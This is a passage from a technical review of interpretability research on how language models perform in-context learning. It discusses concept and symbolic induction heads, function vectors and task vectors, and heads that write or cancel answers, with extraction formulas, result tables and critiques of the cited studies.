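For the grammatical links between a verb and its subject or object, the highest indices were close to 0.3. They stayed below 0.1 when Ren and colleagues used the tenth token of the text in place of the related word. This comparison is lenient because subjects and objects usually stand close to their verb, so a head that promoted all nearby words would also score higher for them than for a word at a fixed position. Each of the seven semantic relations stood out in 5 to 15 heads.

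The argument that these heads matter for in-context learning is based on timing during training. Ren and colleagues trained a second model and tested it on classification prompts throughout. After about 1.6 billion tokens, it began to answer with a number, as the examples did, but it needed about 4 billion to start giving the right number. Copying scores began to rise before either change, while the relation indices of some heads rose only around the time the model started giving the right number. But other heads' relation indices rose from the start. Timing alone also does not show that correct classification depends on these heads.

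A model does not necessarily use a relation that one of its heads represents. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) ranked the heads of four Llama and Qwen models in two ways. The first ranking was by how consistently a head's output grouped prompts by their relation, such as antonym or cause and effect, across languages and question formats. The second was by how much patching in the head's output raised the probability of the correct answer. The top 20 heads in the two rankings had one head in common in two of the models, four in another and none in the fourth.

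### Copying word pieces and copying whole words

Feucht and colleagues propose that language models have two kinds of induction head, and give causal evidence that the two do different work. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word. The proposal borrows from the psychology of reading, in which one route converts letters into sounds and another goes directly to a word's meaning. A patient who had lost the first route, and so had to rely on meaning, read "canary" as "parrot".

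To find the concept heads, they built prompts in which a series of random tokens ends in "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The same random tokens then appear again, followed by "w". In a corrupted version, other tokens replace the first copy, so nothing earlier in the prompt indicates that "ax" should follow "w". They took one head's output at the position just before the final "w" in the intact run and patched it into the corrupted one. A head that copies single tokens would promote "w" at that position. If the probability of "ax" rises one step later, the head has carried information about more than the next token. The head's concept copying score is the average rise over 1,024 names and other entities. For the token copying score, they used random tokens instead of a word and measured the probability of the next token.

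The two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in Llama-2-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. The two kinds of head also attend to different parts of a word. When "waxwing" is about to appear again, token heads attend to its first piece, "w", while concept heads tend to attend to its last, "wing", where the model has processed the whole word. Single concept heads have tiny effects. The strongest one in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second piece by only 0.0011, about ten times as much as the next strongest. The argument therefore depends on removing or patching many heads together.

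Suppose a model has to copy "waxwing", translate it into Russian, or copy a meaningless string of tokens. The two routes lead to these predictions:

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy "waxwing" | Succeeds through the meaning, perhaps with a near-synonym | Succeeds piece by piece |
| Translate "waxwing" into Russian | Succeeds | Fails, because the token route supplies only "w" |
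| Copy a meaningless string | Fails, because the string has no meaning to carry over | Succeeds |

Feucht and colleagues tested such predictions with lists of ten words, each followed by a second list that the model had to complete with copies, translations, synonyms or antonyms. They used 1,024 prompts per task and mean-ablated the highest-scoring heads. In Llama-2-7b, removing token heads ruined nonsense copying but left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact. Removing concept heads damaged those three tasks but left nonsense copying intact. The model could still copy English words after either ablation. Because each ablation spared what the other damaged, the results cannot be explained by one group of heads being more important for every task.

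The separation was less clean elsewhere. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also made nonsense copying less accurate. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, which the account doesn't predict. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest the two kinds of heads may be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. In Llama-2-7b, the separation was also weaker for single-token words, where a token head can move the whole word.

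With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. It dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and rearranged the rest, but kept most of the meaning. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression, while the other three models got the loop wrong. When OLMo had to repeat a list of English words, it produced phrases such as "English to French" instead. These are single examples, and some look more like general damage than a surviving ability to copy by meaning.

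Patching shows more directly what the concept heads carry. Researchers ran Llama-2-7b on a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish into Italian, then copied the outputs of its concept heads into its run on a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". If the heads had carried the Italian word itself, the model should have answered in Italian. The effect was strongest with about 80 heads.

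### Matching by role

Some patterns involve no shared meaning. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1 70B on prompts with three lines, such as "iac ^ ilege ^ iac", "ptest ^ yi ^ ptest" and "ks ^ ixe ^". The rule here is ABA (the third item repeats the first), so the answer is "ks". Other prompts followed the rule ABB. The model answered correctly 95% of the time.

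A literal induction head would be no use here. The last token, "^", has occurred five times before, followed by "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe", all of them wrong. Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of heads solve the task in sequence:

| Head type | Layers | Attends from | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | Second "iac" | First "iac" | This item has role A |
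| Symbolic induction | Middle | End of the prompt | Second "iac", second "ptest" | The next item has role A |
| Retrieval | Late | End of the prompt | "ks" | "ks" |

To separate roles from tokens, the experimenters paired this prompt with "ilege ^ iac ^ iac", "yi ^ ptest ^ ptest", "ixe ^ ks ^". This second prompt follows the ABB rule but has the same third items and correct answer as the first. If a head's output at the third item represents only the token, copying it from the second prompt into the first should leave the answer at "ks". If it represents the role, the answer should move towards "ixe", which is correct for neither prompt. A small number of early and middle heads had this effect. They identified the retrieval heads with a different pair of prompts, which followed the same rule as each other but had the two items in the last line swapped.

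Ablation also supports the account. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one type soon reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while the control condition required removing almost all heads to get the same result. However, the control heads were the lowest-scoring in the same layers, and random heads would have been a harder comparison.

The heads fit the proposed scheme only approximately, because the outputs of the first two types still contained some information about the particular tokens. In an extended version of the paper, Yang and colleagues cover 13 models and add analogies between letter strings and between words. They report robust evidence for the scheme in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families and less clear results in GPT-2.

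The mechanism seems to be present even when the prompt has too few examples for the model to use it reliably. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the three stages in three model families and found that the causal contribution of single heads increased by up to eightfold as the number of examples rose from one to ten. Patching activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised one-example accuracy from 17% to 88%.

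But a network can learn the task with only one of the three kinds of heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 small on only the ABA and ABB rules. They found three symbol abstraction heads in the first layer, but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. The models instead stored the two items of the last line in separate directions of the residual stream and rotated these depending on the rule, so that the right item reached the output.

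Li and Webb also swapped the average activation for role A with that for role B at the third item, and counted how often the answer changed to the one given by the opposite rule. With a vocabulary of 500 tokens or more, it changed in close to 100% of cases. With 100 tokens it changed in only 5%, although these models also solved the task, at first apparently by relying on token statistics. Training them on ten rules instead of two raised this rate to 95%. Networks without attention heads also passed the test when their training data was varied enough. Passing is therefore evidence that a network represents roles, but it doesn't show which components do so.

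Research on long contexts also uses the term "retrieval head" for a head that copies a passage from a distant part of the prompt into the answer. Researchers commonly test for such heads by hiding a sentence in a long text and checking whether the head attends to the token that the model is about to output. These heads copy literally, whereas Yang and colleagues' retrieval heads select a token by its role.

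### How much the word "induction" can cover

If induction heads are allowed to match by meaning, grammar or role, almost any useful head might qualify. The loose rule requires only that A\* resemble A in some representation. Every attention head matches queries with keys, so someone who can choose the kind of resemblance after inspecting a head can nearly always find one that fits. Even a previous-token head would count if neighbouring positions were treated as similar. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning would then mean little more than that attention heads account for most of it.

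The meaning of "induction" has drifted. A semantic induction head need not respond to an earlier occurrence of the current token, and it promotes a different token from the one it attends to, so the term no longer requires either part of the original definition. Yang and colleagues explicitly use "induction" for any prediction from the transitions between items in the prompt.

Olsson and colleagues report that their three abstract heads also meet the strict definition of an induction head on random tokens. A head can fail that test, but the test covers only literal copying, and three hand-picked heads cannot show that strict induction heads generally match abstract patterns too. In Llama-3.1 70B, scores for literal prefix matching and symbolic induction correlated at only 0.13, so one explains less than 2% of the variance in the other.

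The evidence for concept and symbolic heads is stronger because researchers predicted which tasks an ablation should spare or which wrong answer a patch should produce. One of these predictions failed in Pythia, which shows that they were falsifiable. A comparable test for semantic induction heads would be to remove them and check whether the model loses the relations they encode but can still copy literally.

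Different names can also refer to the same heads. Symbolic induction scores correlate at 0.82 with the scores that identify FV heads, whose outputs make up function vectors. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and FV heads are essentially the same set. Concept heads overlap less with FV heads. In each of the two Llama models that Feucht and colleagues tested, the same head scores highest on both measures, but the correlation across all heads is weak, and patching the two groups has different effects. When they patched FV heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, Llama-2-7b still translated the German word, but into English.

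## Function vectors: how a task is extracted from a few heads

When patched function vector (FV) heads made Llama-2-7b translate a German word from its prompt into English, the heads supplied only the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) showed how to find such heads and sum their average outputs into one vector per task. When they added this function vector to a prompt with no examples, the model still often performed the task. They did most of their detailed tests on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers of 16 heads each.

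Todd and colleagues first tried a cruder vector, the average of the whole residual stream after layer 12 of GPT-J at the last token of many antonym prompts. When they added it at the same layer while the model read a new word with no examples, the model produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The residual stream therefore holds some information about the task, along with much else. To isolate the task information, they searched the attention heads, because only heads can bring information from the examples to the last token.

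### The extraction algorithm

If the task $t$ is finding antonyms, for example, each prompt contains ten pairs, such as "hot" and "cold", followed by a new word whose antonym the model must supply. The procedure has six steps.

1. Run the model on a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts with correct pairs, using only prompts that the model answers correctly. For each head $h$, average the output $a_h$ that it adds to the residual stream at the last token:

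$$\bar a_h^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_h(p).$$

2. Take 25 other prompts and shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" may come with "bad" and "good" with "cold". The examples no longer show a rule.

3. Run the model on each shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ twice, once normally and once with the output of a single head replaced by its average from step 1. The head's effect is the gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

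$$e_h(\tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y],$$

where $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$.

4. Repeat this for every head and every task. Let $E_{h,t}$ be the average effect of head $h$ over the 25 shuffled prompts of task $t$. The head's FV score, which Todd and colleagues call its average indirect effect, is the mean of these averages over all $n$ tasks:

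$$\mathrm{FV}(h) = \frac{E_{h,1} + E_{h,2} + \dots + E_{h,n}}{n}.$$

5. Put the heads with the highest scores into a set $\mathcal{A}$ and sum their averages for the task at hand: $v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t}$. This is the function vector.

6. Run the model on a new prompt and add $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token, after one chosen layer.

Suppose the new word in a shuffled prompt is "big", and the model gives "small" a probability of 0.20. If patching in one head's antonym average raises that probability to 0.26, the head has an effect of 0.06 on this prompt. In GPT-J, the highest FV score was about 0.053, which means that the top-scoring head raised the probability of the right answer by about 5 percentage points on average. In the largest model, the highest score was lower, at about 0.037.

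The set $\mathcal{A}$ is the same for every task, so in GPT-J the antonym vector and the English-to-French vector come from the same ten heads and differ only in those heads' average outputs. This works because the heads with large effects were fairly consistent across tasks. Todd and colleagues chose ten because, for most tasks, adding heads beyond around ten brought little further benefit. For larger models, they increased the number roughly in proportion to model size.

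| Model | Heads in the sum | Heads in the model | Layer at which the vector is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 10 | 448 | 9 of 28 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 20 | 1,024 | 11 of 32 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 50 | 1,600 | 14 of 40 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 50 | 2,816 | 15 of 44 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 100 | 5,120 | 26 of 80 |

The sum uses about 2 to 3% of a model's heads, most of them in the middle layers. Finding them takes a lot of compute. For GPT-J, which had 18 suitable tasks, steps 3 and 4 require 448 × 18 × 25 = 201,600 patched runs.

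Step 6 adds the outputs of heads from many layers at a single layer. One of GPT-J's ten heads is in layer 24, but its output is added to the residual stream at layer 9. Todd and colleagues argue that nearby layers share a vector space, but layers 9 and 24 are hardly nearby. They also tested adding each head's average output at its own layer instead. On shuffled prompts, this did equally well on all six tasks they compared. Without examples, it matched the function vector on most tasks, but did worse on English-to-French translation and better on past tenses. Adding everything at one layer is evidently convenient but not what makes the method work.

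### How well the vectors transfer

The main test covered six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. Each model received a prompt with either ten shuffled examples or none.

| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
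| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. Including the questions the model gets wrong changed the results for GPT-J very little. An answer of several tokens counts as correct if its first token is right.

Shuffled examples still show the format and the kind of word that should come next, which is probably why the models got a third to a half of these questions right without the vector. The vector then has to supply only the relation between question and answer, whereas without examples it has to supply the format and kind of word too, and accuracy is lower. The gap is larger for the cruder vector made by averaging the whole residual stream. Added at layer 9 of GPT-J, it reached 79.5% on shuffled prompts but only 9.5%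 without examples. It worked better for antonyms at layer 12, so layer 9 may not be its best layer, but even at layer 12 it fell well short of the function vector, which reached about 48% on antonyms.

In one set of measurements, GPT-J's accuracy on the original six tasks ranged from 19.7% for past tenses to 83.2% for capital cities. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J averaged 46.1% without examples and Llama 2 (70B) averaged 74.2%.

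In prompts without examples, function vectors worked best when added in the early and middle layers, and their effect dropped to almost nothing about two thirds of the way through the model. A vector that only raised the logits of the right words should still work near the end, so Todd and colleagues conclude that function vectors trigger a computation in the layers after the one where they are added.

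A function vector might also depend on the question-and-answer layout of the prompts it came from. A test on GPT-J used 20 other layouts. With the vector added, average accuracy was 76.2% with shuffled examples and 40.0% with no examples, compared with 32.3% and 6.2% without the vector. Accuracy with the vector was lower on average than with the original layout, and it varied more.

Ordinary sentences are a harder test. Todd and colleagues inserted a word into a sentence such as 'The word "limitless", means', added the vector at the last token and at every token the model generated, and checked whether the target word appeared within the first five generated tokens. With the antonym vector, GPT-J continued this sentence with "finite". The next table gives the range of accuracies over five sentence patterns. Capital cities had three patterns of their own and a limit of ten tokens.

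| Task | GPT-J alone | With function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0–2.7% | 46.0–67.7% |
| Capitalisation | 3.7–12.5% | 76.1–97.8% |
| Capital cities | 3.9–23.2% | 56.7–72.4% |
| English to French | 0–0.3% | 19.0–51.2% |
| Past tenses | 0–0.7% | 16.1–67.2% |
| Plurals | 0–0.3% | 36.0–82.9% |

GPT-J alone scores low, as expected, because these sentences contain no cue for an antonym or a translation. With the vector, the figures are close to those for prompts without examples. For four of the tasks, the lowest figure came from the pattern "When I think of x, I usually". A natural continuation begins with "think of", which uses two of the five tokens allowed before the answer can appear, so the token limit may explain part of the drop.

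Adding a function vector can even override the wording of the prompt. When a prompt introduced a synonym for "erroneous", GPT-J with the antonym vector completed it with "correct". With the English-to-French vector, the model sometimes also wrote the following sentence in French, although the vector came from single-word examples.

### What FV heads attend to

At the last token of a few-shot prompt, GPT-J's ten FV heads attend most strongly to the answers in the examples, such as "cold" in an antonym prompt. This pattern held for all six tasks.

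A literal induction head would do the same here, because the marker at the end of the prompt has already occurred ten times, each time followed by an answer. The two kinds of head therefore cannot be distinguished by their attention on few-shot prompts. Todd and colleagues instead measured prefix matching on repeated random tokens. Three of the ten heads had fairly high scores (0.49, 0.56 and 0.31), while several others did not attend in the induction pattern at all. Some heads also had high prefix-matching scores but low FV scores. The two groups overlap, and only ablation can show which group few-shot learning depends on.

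### Task vectors: replacing a hidden state

In the same year, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, extracted task information without singling out any heads. Their prompts use an arrow, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", to which the right answer is "Yellow". They propose that the model handles such a prompt in two stages. In the first $L$ layers it compresses the examples $S$ into a vector $\theta(S)$ at the final arrow, and in the remaining layers it applies the rule that $\theta$ represents to the query $x$:

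$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta(S)),$$

where $T$ is the whole model. If this is right, $\theta$ should not depend on the query, and the later layers should not need the examples.

Neither condition has to hold in a normal run, because the arrow can attend to everything before it. To enforce them, Hendel and colleagues first ran the model on the examples with a dummy query, such as "Plum", and stored the residual stream at the final arrow after layer $L$. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the residual stream at the arrow, at the same layer, with the stored vector $\theta$. The second run contains no examples, so any information about the task must come from $\theta$.

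They tested 18 tasks on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, including GPT-J, and chose $L$ by trying every layer on separate questions. The best layer was at a similar intermediate depth in every model. The patched models kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor the patch, accuracy was 10 to 20%. On antonyms, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 0.80 with examples, 0.74 with the task vector and 0.19 with neither.

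The results behind the averages were uneven. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA already returned the first item of a list 96% of the time without examples, so the task vector could add almost nothing. The smallest Pythia model scored 0.76 on English-to-Spanish translation with examples but only 0.26 with the vector.

Hendel and colleagues also tested whether a model still uses the examples when they are available. They left examples of one task in the prompt and patched in the vector of another task.

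| Examples in the prompt | Vector patched in | Accuracy on the prompt's task, no patch | Accuracy on the vector's task, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Convert to upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model mostly followed the vector, even though its later layers could still attend to the contradictory examples. This supports the two-stage account, though for only three pairs of tasks. Hendel and colleagues also extracted 50 vectors per task with different examples and dummy queries, and found that vectors from the same task were closer to each other than to vectors from other tasks.

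Both methods take a vector from the last token of a few-shot prompt, insert it in the middle of the network and get the model to perform the task on a new word. They differ in which vector they take and how they insert it.

| | Function vector | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from | The outputs of selected heads | The whole residual stream after one layer |
| Prompts behind one vector | 100, averaged | One, with a dummy query |
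| Insertion | Added to the residual stream | Replaces the residual stream |
| Search | Patch every head | Try every layer |

Replacement discards any information about the query that the first $L$ layers moved to the arrow, so the later layers must get "Corn" from its own position. The stored vector may also contain traces of "Plum". Addition keeps the information about the query, but a residual stream holds much that is unrelated to the task, and adding an average residual stream to another roughly doubles any part that all prompts share. This may be one reason why Todd and colleagues' average of the whole stream did poorly without examples, while Hendel and colleagues succeeded with a similar vector. The tasks, layers and layouts also differed, so comparing the two sets of results does not establish this explanation.

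Function vectors show which components carry the task information. A task vector cannot show this because it combines the outputs of all earlier heads and feed-forward blocks.

Later papers often blur this distinction. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) credits both groups with independently discovering "task vectors", and describes the usual method as averaging the residual stream at the arrows over many prompts, then adding the result to a prompt without examples. This is close to the crude average that Todd and colleagues started with. According to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), other researchers improved task vectors by combining several layers and several arrows, but how the vectors arise is still poorly understood. The term "task vector" also has an older meaning, a direction in a model's weight space that corresponds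 to a task.

### Heads that write the answer and heads that cancel it

A head's FV score can be negative, and the extraction algorithm simply leaves such heads out. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, examined heads on both sides of zero. The study used three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters and two families of number rules. Each prompt gives four pairs of numbers with the label A or B, then a fifth pair to label:

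"3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,"

The hidden rule in this example assigns A when the two numbers add up to more than 7, so the answer is A. But the four labelled pairs fit another rule from the same family equally well. That rule assigns A when the second number exceeds 3, and it would give the answer B.

Wang did not use Todd and colleagues' score to find the heads. He first measured how far each head's output pointed in the direction that favours the correct label over the wrong one, and how much of this depended on the labels in the examples. This yielded 20 to 30 candidates in each combination of model and rule family. He then built pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules. Let $R$ be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. If changing the rule lowers $R$ from $R^{\text{clean}}$ to $R^{\text{corr}}$, and patching one head's direct contribution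 gives $R^{\text{direct}}$, the head's effect is the average over pairs of

$$\frac{R^{\text{direct}} - R^{\text{corr}}}{R^{\text{clean}} - R^{\text{corr}}}.$$

A head is a writer if its average effect is statistically significant and at least 0.05, and a canceller if that effect is statistically significant and −0.05 or less. A writer at 0.05 restores 5% of the difference that changing the rule makes, while a canceller moves the model further from the correct label.

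Wang then set the outputs of each group to zero on 500 new prompts. The last three columns show the average change in $R$, in nats.

| Rule family and model | Writers | Cancellers | Without writers | Without cancellers | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, 410M | 8 | 6 | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Comparisons, 1B | 9 | 4 | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
| Comparisons, 1.4B | 10 | 4 | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 |
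| Divisibility, 410M | 8 | 3 | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 |
| Divisibility, 1B | 8 | 6 | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |
| Divisibility, 1.4B | 11 | 4 | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 |

The first row shows that group ablations can be misleading. Removing all 14 heads at once causes no average change because two large effects offset each other, so someone who ran only that test might wrongly conclude that the heads do not matter.

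Removing the cancellers also raised accuracy in all six cases, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The largest gain was in the 410M model, which rose from 54.6% to 61.4% on the comparison rules. These models started not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, and a gain of 2.4 points is only 12 answers in 500, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single gain. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with their averages instead of zeros, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +7.4 points.

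Writer heads put 34 to 52% of their attention on the labels in the examples. Canceller heads put 9 to 17 percentage points less there and attended more to the punctuation before the answer. Even so, the negative effect of most cancellers came mainly from the content of the examples and the query. For the strongest canceller in each setting, Wang shuffled the value vectors across positions while keeping the attention weights fixed, and this removed 52 to 83% of the negative contribution.

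Both labels depend on the task. Heads that acted as cancellers on one number task supported the correct answer as a group when the model had to produce antonyms, but still opposed it on capital cities. The FV score averages a head's effects over tasks, so a head that helps on some tasks and hurts on others can score near zero and drop out of the sum, even if it matters for each task individually. Wang selected the heads differently and worked with small models, so it is unclear how many of Todd and colleagues' high-scoring heads behave like this.

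### Selecting heads by their departure from the average

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) avoid the search over heads in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They estimate what a head's output would be if it depended only on which tokens are present, and treat the rest of its output as specific to the prompt.

The estimate uses two averages from a large sample of text. $W_{st}$ is the average attention that a head gives from a token $s$ to a token $t$ when $t$ is present, and $\mu_t$ is the average value vector that $t$ supplies. For a prompt $X$ ending in $s$, and with each token occurring only once for simplicity, the predicted attention and output are

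$$\hat A_{st} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}, \qquad \hat z = \sum_{t \in X} \hat A_{st}\, \mu_t.$$

If a head's average attention from a colon is 0.03 to "hot", 0.03 to "cold" and 0.06 to a comma, then in a prompt with only these three tokens the predicted weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose the head instead gives "cold" a weight of 0.8 because "cold" is an answer in an example. Its output $z$ then differs from the predicted output $\hat z$, and $1 - \cos(z, \hat z)$ measures how much. The outputs can differ because the head attends to unusual positions, or because those positions hold unusual content that earlier layers have added from the prompt.

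The prediction ignores the order of tokens, so it cannot represent which answer belongs to which question. Deviation from it should therefore be larger when a prompt requires in-context learning. Averaged over all heads of GPT-2 small, the deviation was 0.29 on random tokens, 0.37 on few-shot prompts and 0.46 on repeated sequences. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding averages were 0.41, 0.50 and 0.54.

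To build a function vector, Adler and colleagues select the heads with the largest deviations on a task and add their differences $z - \hat z$ to a new prompt. They report accuracy comparable to that of heads selected by patching. Selecting the heads takes a single forward pass and as little as one prompt that shows the behaviour, whereas the original search took many thousands of patched runs. The averages require a separate pass over about 2 million tokens of text, but only once per model.

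Before adding a head's average output to the vector, Adler and colleagues also subtract the part that the head would produce in most texts containing the same tokens. Todd and colleagues add the full average.

However, deviation is not a causal measure, and it can be large for reasons unrelated to a task. In a ranking of GPT-2 small's heads by a related score on ordinary text, the top 20 included three induction heads and five heads that move information about absolute position. The size of a deviation also does not indicate its sign. The strongest cancellers in Wang's models depend on the content of the examples, so they would probably deviate from their averages too. Selecting heads by size alone could therefore put them into the same sum as the writers.

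## What a function vector contains and where it fails

Adding the antonym vector to a prompt makes a model produce antonyms, but this alone does not show that the vector represents the antonym relation. The vector might only make certain words more likely, or depend on the layout and language of the prompts it came from. Researchers have tested both possibilities and looked for tasks that no single vector can trigger.

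### Rebuilding the vector from its most likely words

Todd and colleagues used GPT-J's final step to convert each function vector directly into next-token probabilities. For most tasks, the most probable words were the right kind of answer. The capital-city vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the past-tense vector gave "received", "changed" and "killed". The antonym vector gave words about opposition, such as "counterpart" and "negate", but the English-to-French vector gave mostly meaningless fragments.

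If a function vector did nothing more than favour these words, any other vector that favoured them equally should work just as well. To test this, let $D(v)$ be the probabilities that a vector $v$ produces in the final step, and let $Q_k$ be the probabilities from the function vector, restricted to its $k$ most likely tokens. Todd and colleagues searched for

$$\hat v_k = \arg\min_v \mathrm{CE}(Q_k, D(v)),$$

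where the cross-entropy CE is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. They did this for the top 100 tokens and for all 50,000 or so, and got a close match each time. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples.

| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
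| Capital cities | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tenses | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For four of the six tasks, the top 100 tokens gave no useful improvement over GPT-J with no vector, which averages 5.5% on these tasks. Accuracy was much higher on the capital-city task, perhaps because its data set has only 197 countries, so 100 tokens can cover many of the answers.

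The last column is harder to interpret. GPT-J's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so 50,000 probabilities are more than enough to determine a vector's direction. A rebuilt vector that matches all of them should resemble the original whatever the original contains, so its 42.0% on French is not evidence that the French vector is a word list. The probabilities don't determine the vector's length, because the model rescales the vector before the final step, and a wrong length could explain some of the failures.

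A function vector could also be a fixed offset between word vectors. In older word-embedding models, subtracting "France" from "Paris" and adding "Poland" gives a vector close to "Warsaw". Todd and colleagues point out that no such offset can produce antonyms. If $v$ leads from "big" to "small" and also from "small" to "big", then

$$w_{\text{big}} + v = w_{\text{small}}, \qquad w_{\text{small}} + v = w_{\text{big}},$$

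and adding the two equations gives $2v = 0$. The antonym vector does work in both directions, so the layers after it must do more than carry a sum through to the output.

The argument does not apply to one-way relations such as capitals. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, model these as actual vector addition. In their model, each answer is the sum of a task part $a$ ("capital city") and a specific part $b$ ("China"), while the query contains the same $b$ but only a tenth of $a$. Adding $a$ to the query therefore gives almost exactly the direction of the answer. They prove that a simplified Transformer learns this arithmetic when trained on question-and-answer sentences, but not when trained on bare pairs of words and labels. They claim this only for some factual tasks with one-token answers.

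### Adding and subtracting vectors

If function vectors have separate parts for separate operations, it should be possible to recombine the parts. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". From examples, they extracted vectors for three tasks: repeating the first item ("Italy"), naming the capital of the first item ("Rome") and repeating the last item ("France"). They then built a vector for a fourth task, naming the capital of the last item:

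$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{first, capital}} + v_{\text{last, copy}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}.$$

This works if each vector is the sum of a part for the position and a part for the operation. The parts for "first" and "copy" then cancel, leaving "last" and "capital".

Each cell in the table gives two accuracies, the first with a vector extracted from examples of the combined task and the second with the composed vector. The prompts contained no examples.

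| Operation on the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 (13B) | Llama 2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.37 | 0.91 / 0.94 |
| Company that makes a product | 0.30 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.60 | 0.34 / 0.34 |
| Capitalisation | 0.64 / 0.76 | 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.93 / 0.95 |
| Past tense | 0.18 / 0.29 | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.93 / 0.94 |
| Antonym | 0.02 / 0.07 | 0.26 / 0.17 | 0.43 / 0.47 |
| English to French | 0.16 / 0.06 | 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.13 / 0.17 |

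The composed vector for capitals raised GPT-J's accuracy to 0.60, while ten proper examples in the prompt gave only 0.32. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama, the same composition did about half as well as the extracted vector. In the largest model, composed vectors did at least as well as extracted ones on all eight tasks that Todd and colleagues tried. The composed vector for French translation failed in every model. The largest model scored 0.84 on that task with examples, but its extracted vector reached only 0.13, so the failure is weak evidence about composition.

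All these compositions combine choosing an item with changing it. Todd and colleagues suggest that language models may handle these two steps with different mechanisms, which would make their vectors unusually easy to separate. The results do not show whether one could compose two changes, such as finding an antonym and then translating it.

### A task vector as a single demonstration

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (June 2025) proposes that a task vector acts like a single worked example, formed as a weighted sum of the examples in the original prompt. This would limit the tasks that one vector can represent, and the paper shows this limit in a simplified model.

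Suppose each example consists of a vector $x_i$ and an answer $y_i = W x_i$, where the matrix $W$ is the task. In linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the weight of an example is simply the dot product of its input with the query $x$. Apart from constant factors, the best single layer then predicts

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_i \cdot x) = W'x, \qquad W' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i^\top.$$

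Each term $y_i x_i^\top$ has rank one, meaning that its output is always a multiple of $y_i$. A sum of $n$ such terms can have rank $n$, up to the dimension of the vectors. With enough varied examples, $W'$ approximates any $W$.

A task vector replaces the $n$ examples with a single one whose input is $\sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and whose answer is $\sum_i \beta_i y_i$, for some weights $\beta_i$. The estimate of the task becomes

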